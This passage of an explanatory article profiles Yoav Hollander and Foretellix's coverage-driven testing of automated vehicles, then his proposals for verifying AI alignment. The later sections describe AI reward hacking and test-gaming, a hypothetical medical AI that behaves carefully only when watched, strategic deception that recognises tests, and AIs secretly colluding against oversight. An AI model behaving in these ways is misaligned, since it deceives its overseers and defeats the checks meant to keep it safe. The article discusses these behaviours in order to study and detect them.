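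The simplest way around it is to skip the sensors and tell the driving software where the surrounding objects are, with some random error added. This tests how the car plans its movements but leaves out perception, which is often what engineers worry about most. A reader suggested testing the two halves separately. Hollander replied that people already did, but most of those he had spoken to thought it was not nearly enough. How well a car perceives an object depends on distance and visibility, and a particular chain of events could combine with a perception error to cause a fault that separate tests would miss.

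Each of the other methods had drawbacks. Recordings of real drives are realistic, but if the recorded car turned left and the software under test turns right, the recording is no longer useful. They also contain few dangerous moments. Video-game engines could draw any scene but produced no radar or lidar data. Three-dimensional models of real streets could supply data for every sensor, though not accurately enough to test the sensors' own rare failures. Machine-learning systems that generate images mostly made single frames. Test tracks have real objects, but engineers have a limited choice of them and cannot control them precisely.

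Since no method was good enough alone, Hollander wanted software that would determine which scenarios could run on which platform, adapt them and add up the coverage from all of them. Portable Stimulus does something similar for chips. The sensor problem has eased but not disappeared. In 2025 Foretellix connected its platform to Nvidia's tools for realistic sensor simulation, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. But according to Foretellix's *Why High-Fidelity Sensor Simulation Is Critical for AV Development and Testing*, accurate radar simulation requires detailed modelling of each sensor.

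## What is Foretellix, and what does Hollander do there now?

Foretellix sells software for testing automated vehicles, mostly in simulation. Hollander had blogged under that name since 2015, and he founded the company in early 2018 with Ziv Binyamini, a former Verisity colleague, and Gil Amid, a former Intel vice president. In *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix* (Sinai, 2020), Binyamini, the chief executive, says they thought driving now had the same problem that chips had twenty years earlier.

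*Foretellix*, an index of stories about the company on the Israeli news site CTech, has a March 2019 headline about a former chief executive of Xilinx joining the board. This was presumably Moshe Gavrielov, another Verisity colleague, who ran that company before Xilinx and whom Foretellix now lists as its chairman.

### Testing a cut-in

In a cut-in, another car changes lanes and ends up just ahead of the automated car. A directed test would fix every detail of this. With Foretellix's software, an engineer describes the manoeuvre once, as a scenario, and leaves the details open within limits, much as an e program leaves open the size of a packet. A simple version might have these parameters, with ranges invented for illustration:

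| Parameter | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60–130 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–130 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–60 m |
| Road | straight or curved |
| Weather and light | clear, rain or snow; day or night |
| Fault | none, burst tyre or failed camera |

The software picks random values that obey the rules and runs the simulation. Many purely random runs would be too easy, because if the other car is faster, it pulls away. The danger depends largely on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. An automated car doing 108 km/h behind a car doing 72 km/h gains 10 metres every second, so a 20-metre gap leaves two seconds. To get hard cases, an engineer can add a rule that the time to collision must be below two seconds and let the software find speeds and gaps that fit.

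An automated car makes its own decisions, unlike a packet, which keeps the size the tester gives it. If the car brakes early because the other car is drifting over, the gap will be larger than planned, so the software has to measure what actually happened. Hollander (2025) explained in his slides *Spec bugs* that the software searches each run for stretches of time that match a scenario and stores them in a database with their measurements. It can also search recordings of real drives, so a cut-in on a public road can fill the same coverage table as a simulated one.

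Checkers are harder to write for driving than for chips. A collision is an obvious failure, but a very short time to collision is also worth reporting, because it may lead engineers to a fault that causes crashes in other conditions. Traffic rules have exceptions. In Foretellix's *AI, Autonomy, V&V and Abstractions*, Hollander gives the example of a solid line, which a car must not cross unless it has to avoid a pedestrian. Some faults appear only in statistics, for example when a new software version has 30% more near-collisions per kilometre than the previous one.

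Engineers then use the coverage table to plan the next round. On a typical Monday, they go through the weekend's runs, sort the failures and look for gaps, such as cut-ins on wet curves at night. If the company plans to sell the car in Japan, they add driving on the left. Hollander also recommends mixing many conditions at random, even if each mixture gets only a few runs. He cites a collision between a driverless Cruise taxi and a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. A tester could easily list each of those conditions but might never think to combine them.

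### From M-SDL to OpenSCENARIO DSL

Foretellix first wrote its scenarios in its own language, the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL). The company opened the language to others in 2019, according to *All posts*, the index of its blog. Sinai reported that by August 2020 M-SDL had become the main concept behind OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a planned standard from the automotive standards body ASAM. ASAM now calls the standard OpenSCENARIO DSL, and Foretellix uses it in its own tools.

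When one company supplies the driving software and another the car, writing scenarios in a shared language makes it much easier for the carmaker to reuse the supplier's tests. Hollander thinks the carmaker cannot simply trust those tests, because the car's sensors and brakes may behave differently. He would like suppliers to deliver their whole test environment with the software, so that the carmaker can run and extend it.

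In an author's note to a forum post about AI safety, Hollander (2025) wrote that he had led the creation of the e, Portable Stimulus and OpenSCENARIO DSL standards. This overstates his role in Portable Stimulus, which others wrote from ideas he had helped to invent. The claim is more believable for OpenSCENARIO DSL, which grew out of his own company's language, but it is still his own account.

### Does the method make cars safer?

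In 2020 Volvo recalled 750,000 cars because their automatic emergency braking could fail at certain temperatures. Binyamini told Sinai there was a "very high likelihood" that Foretellix's software would have helped Volvo find the fault before the cars went on sale.

This claim comes from the software's seller. A simulation would have revealed the fault only if engineers had thought to vary the temperature and the simulated braking system reacted to temperature as the real one did. The software also monitors physical test drives, so it might have shown that nobody had tested the brakes in those conditions, but only if temperature was on the coverage list.

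A comparison of crashes or recalls between similar vehicles, some tested this way and some not, would be better evidence. Sales to carmakers are weaker evidence, since they show only that engineers find the software useful. Hollander is more cautious than Binyamini in his slides, where he writes that verification is "never complete" and that it aims at a reasonable approximation.

### Customers, money and training data

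According to CTech's headlines, the company raised $1.5 million in March 2018, $14 million in January 2019, $32 million in September 2021 and $85 million in two stages in 2023. These rounds add up to $132.5 million, but Foretellix (2023) gives a total of $135 million. Part of the difference comes from the first two rounds, which Sinai puts at $2 million and $15 million.

The venture capital firm 83North led the 2023 round. Other investors included Nvidia, Toyota's growth fund, the truck maker Isuzu and the Singaporean investment company Temasek. Foretellix's customers and partners have included the car-parts maker Denso, the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Volvo, and Daimler's self-driving truck business, Torc Robotics. Volvo's truck group and Nvidia are investors as well as partners, so their choice of Foretellix is not entirely independent evidence of its quality.

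Much of the early demand came from ordinary cars. Binyamini said in 2020 that carmakers were cutting budgets for fully driverless vehicles and moving engineers to driver assistance, which was already on the road. One large company tried the software in the cloud that April and May and bought a licence by the end of June.

Since then, companies have changed how they build automated cars, and Foretellix has changed what it sells. Engineers used to write separate modules for seeing, predicting and steering. Increasingly, developers train a single neural network to do most of this. If such a car handles cut-ins badly, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, so developers have to train the network on more cut-ins, by day and night, on straight and curved roads, and at high and low speeds. Training examples need the same variety as tests, and the same software can find or generate both.

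In 2023 Foretellix still described itself as a provider of verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets both its written requirements and people's real needs. Foretellix called its business "data-automation" on an earlier 2026 version of its company page, and the newest version describes tools for selecting real driving data, producing synthetic data and testing vehicles. In November 2025 the company announced a closer integration with DRIVE AV, Nvidia's automated-driving platform.

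Selling training data and tests together has a risk. In *Testing of and with AI*, a talk for ASAM, Golpashin (2026), Foretellix's director of product solutions, warned that an AI driver can overfit to a fixed set of tests, learning to pass them without becoming a better driver. Golpashin compared this to Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen programmed cars to limit their emissions properly only during official tests. Fresh random tests make overfitting harder, but if the training examples and the tests come from the same scenario descriptions, both will lack anything missing from those descriptions.

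In January 2026 Foretellix laid off 29 people, about 18% of its staff, according to CTech's *Foretellix lays off about 18% of its workforce*. It must have had about 160 employees before the cuts, up from around 60 in August 2020. The company said it was becoming more efficient, partly through AI tools, after "another year of significant growth". Foretellix is private, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim of growth against its accounts.

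Foretellix's newest company page lists Hollander as "CTO & Founder" and as a director, and Binyamini and Amid as co-founders. Hollander therefore has much the same position as he had at Verisity, in charge of the technology while someone else runs the business. In 2025 he changed the focus of his blog from cars to AI safety.

### Friendly AI, and a machine for each task

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Hollander first wrote about it in Foretellix's *Verifying friendly AI* (2015), when "friendly AI" was a common name for the goal. He described it as the world's most important engineering project. He thought verification would be especially hard because the first such AI might design a second, which would design a third, and engineers would need to know that all of them were safe.

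Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, had proposed using mathematical proof, and implied that chip makers already verified complex chips that way. Hollander answered that chip makers found most bugs with CDV. In a lecture in Tel Aviv that October, according to the *MIRIx Israel meeting summary*, he said that proof has strong limitations at every level, from one arithmetic unit on a chip to a whole airport. He still assumed that friendly AI would mainly need proof. He lacked the mathematics for that, so he planned to help only indirectly, through his work on vehicles and robots.

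Ten years later he made his own proposal in Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities or better across the board. People would tell an AGI to "build and verify a machine-for-X" rather than do task X itself. An AGI asked to cure cancer would design a limited system for that purpose and test it in simulation, with people and other AIs taking part. It would also help prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system is safe to use. People would make the final decision. The machine could not substantially improve itself, and every new version would have to go through the same process.

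The scheme is attractive because people would be judging a fixed machine with a stated purpose, which is closer to what they already do with cars. But the AGI has to follow the process and accept a human veto, and Hollander says nobody knows how to guarantee this. He also admits that the scheme could fail completely if the AIs doing the design, testing and criticism secretly cooperated. Some requests do not correspond to any machine, and companies racing each other may skip steps.

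Several people asked Hollander how a method with no answer to scheming could be practical. He replied that it would catch many milder problems automatically. It would also leave records for people to inspect, and they could easily request new simulations, so a scheming AI would always risk exposure. This is reasonable, but it does not help much if the AIs that run the simulations are part of the scheme. The proposal drew little public discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. *Verification*, a listing on the forum's mirror GreaterWrong, shows it with 20 points and one comment, which was Hollander's own reply.

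### Misalignment as a bug

Hollander's more recent work begins with the spec bug, which he defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one of his examples, a delivery robot stood in the way of a wheelchair user who was trying to get off a crossing and onto the pavement. Nobody had written a rule against it, probably because nobody had imagined that a robot standing still could be dangerous. In another, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and soldiers called an air strike on themselves.

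AI systems often exploit similar gaps. One AI in a boat-racing game went in circles because that scored more points than racing. It had found a shortcut that its designers had not thought to forbid, and Hollander sees no need to assume malice in such cases. Repeated testing and retraining can usually remove such shortcuts.

He developed this in July 2026 in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, which describes six ways an imaginary medical AI might go wrong. In the simplest, it marks doubtful symptoms as resolved because that earns a better score and no requirement forbids it. In another, it is careful only when a doctor is present. Cases with a doctor present were also more severe during training, so the AI learned to respond to the doctor instead of the severity. A tester can expose this by crossing the two conditions and trying severe cases with no doctor, just as cross coverage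 reveals a missing red ball.

The list continues with an AI that talks itself into recommending expensive treatments, one that knowingly cuts corners, and one that hides its shortcuts only where it expects to be checked. The sixth and last item is strategic deception, in which the AI has a hidden goal, recognises tests and behaves well during them. Hollander thinks the first five are like bugs but the sixth is not. He is fairly confident that his methods can help with much of the first five but "much less confident" about deception, which he accepts may account for most of the risk.

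### Coverage maps for alignment

Hollander's *Coverage driven alignment* (2026) had already described how the method might work in practice. The AI company Anthropic had found that it could reduce bad behaviour by training a model on documents about its principles and on stories of AIs behaving well. Hollander suggested planning those stories, and the tests that follow, with a coverage map. Its dimensions might include the kind of temptation, the AI's role and the severity of the situation.

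Under Hollander's approach, developers could begin by testing pairs of values and let everything else vary at random, instead of trying every combination. Six dimensions of five values each give 15,625 complete combinations, but only 375 ways to pair a value from one dimension with a value from another. In his made-up results, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails only 0.5% of its tests but has had just 23% of the planned number, so it needs more tests. An AI researcher tempted by reputation has had 95% of its planned tests and fails 5.2%, so it needs more training.

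Developers would test again after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results and may undo what it learned earlier. If that had happened, they might have to return to an earlier copy of the model, correct it and repeat the expensive stage. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), Hollander acknowledged that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He thinks the new part is the map, which turns each failure into a wider set of tests and records what nobody has checked.

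A reader whom Hollander addresses as David objected that this is largely superfluous if a company trains an AI to have good character. David wrote that chief executives do not become more ethical with experience, so he would not expect more rounds of training to help. Hollander answered that the company would still need to find out where the good character holds. He added that "be of good character" does not explicitly cover price-fixing, so a company relying on character has more unmapped situations to explore. He is right that testing is still needed, but this does not show that using a map to plan the training stories would work better than Anthropic's existing approach. David also conceded that coverage could matter for detecting damage from reinforcement learning.

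Hollander's most concrete finding is in *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* (2026), about a series of incidents that year in which AI models acted outside their instructions. He examined OpenAI's public tests for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. He found 47 test prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause on when a user has implicitly handed authority to other material, or for those on asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it also has internal tests for models that act on their own, so the real gap may be smaller, but a coverage table should reveal gaps of this kind.

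Choosing the dimensions may be the hardest practical problem. Cut-ins have a fairly short list of parameters, whereas an AI chief executive could run any kind of business with any strategy. Hollander suggests verifying one type of business at a time, but concedes that this may be too much work. He also doubts that companies would pay for the verification, because he sees no AI equivalent of the investigations and lawsuits a carmaker faces after a crash. Zhang, a reader who works on vehicle safety standards, suggested that coverage records could serve as evidence of reasonable care. Hollander agreed, provided the law holds some person or company responsible for what an AI does.

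Strategic deception remains the main limit of Hollander's method. Coverage helps with accidents because engineers can estimate how often they happen, but a low average failure rate offers little protection against an opponent who looks for the one weakness that works. Hollander compares an already misaligned AI to such an opponent, and says his method is much better suited to a mostly aligned model that fails in unusual situations.

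For the harder case, Hollander argues that an AI probably cannot learn to deceive all at once, so developers could keep copies from each stage of training and later search them for the first signs of deception, such as a small difference in behaviour between tests and normal use. This would work only if the early attempts were clumsy enough to notice, and he offers it as a subject for research.
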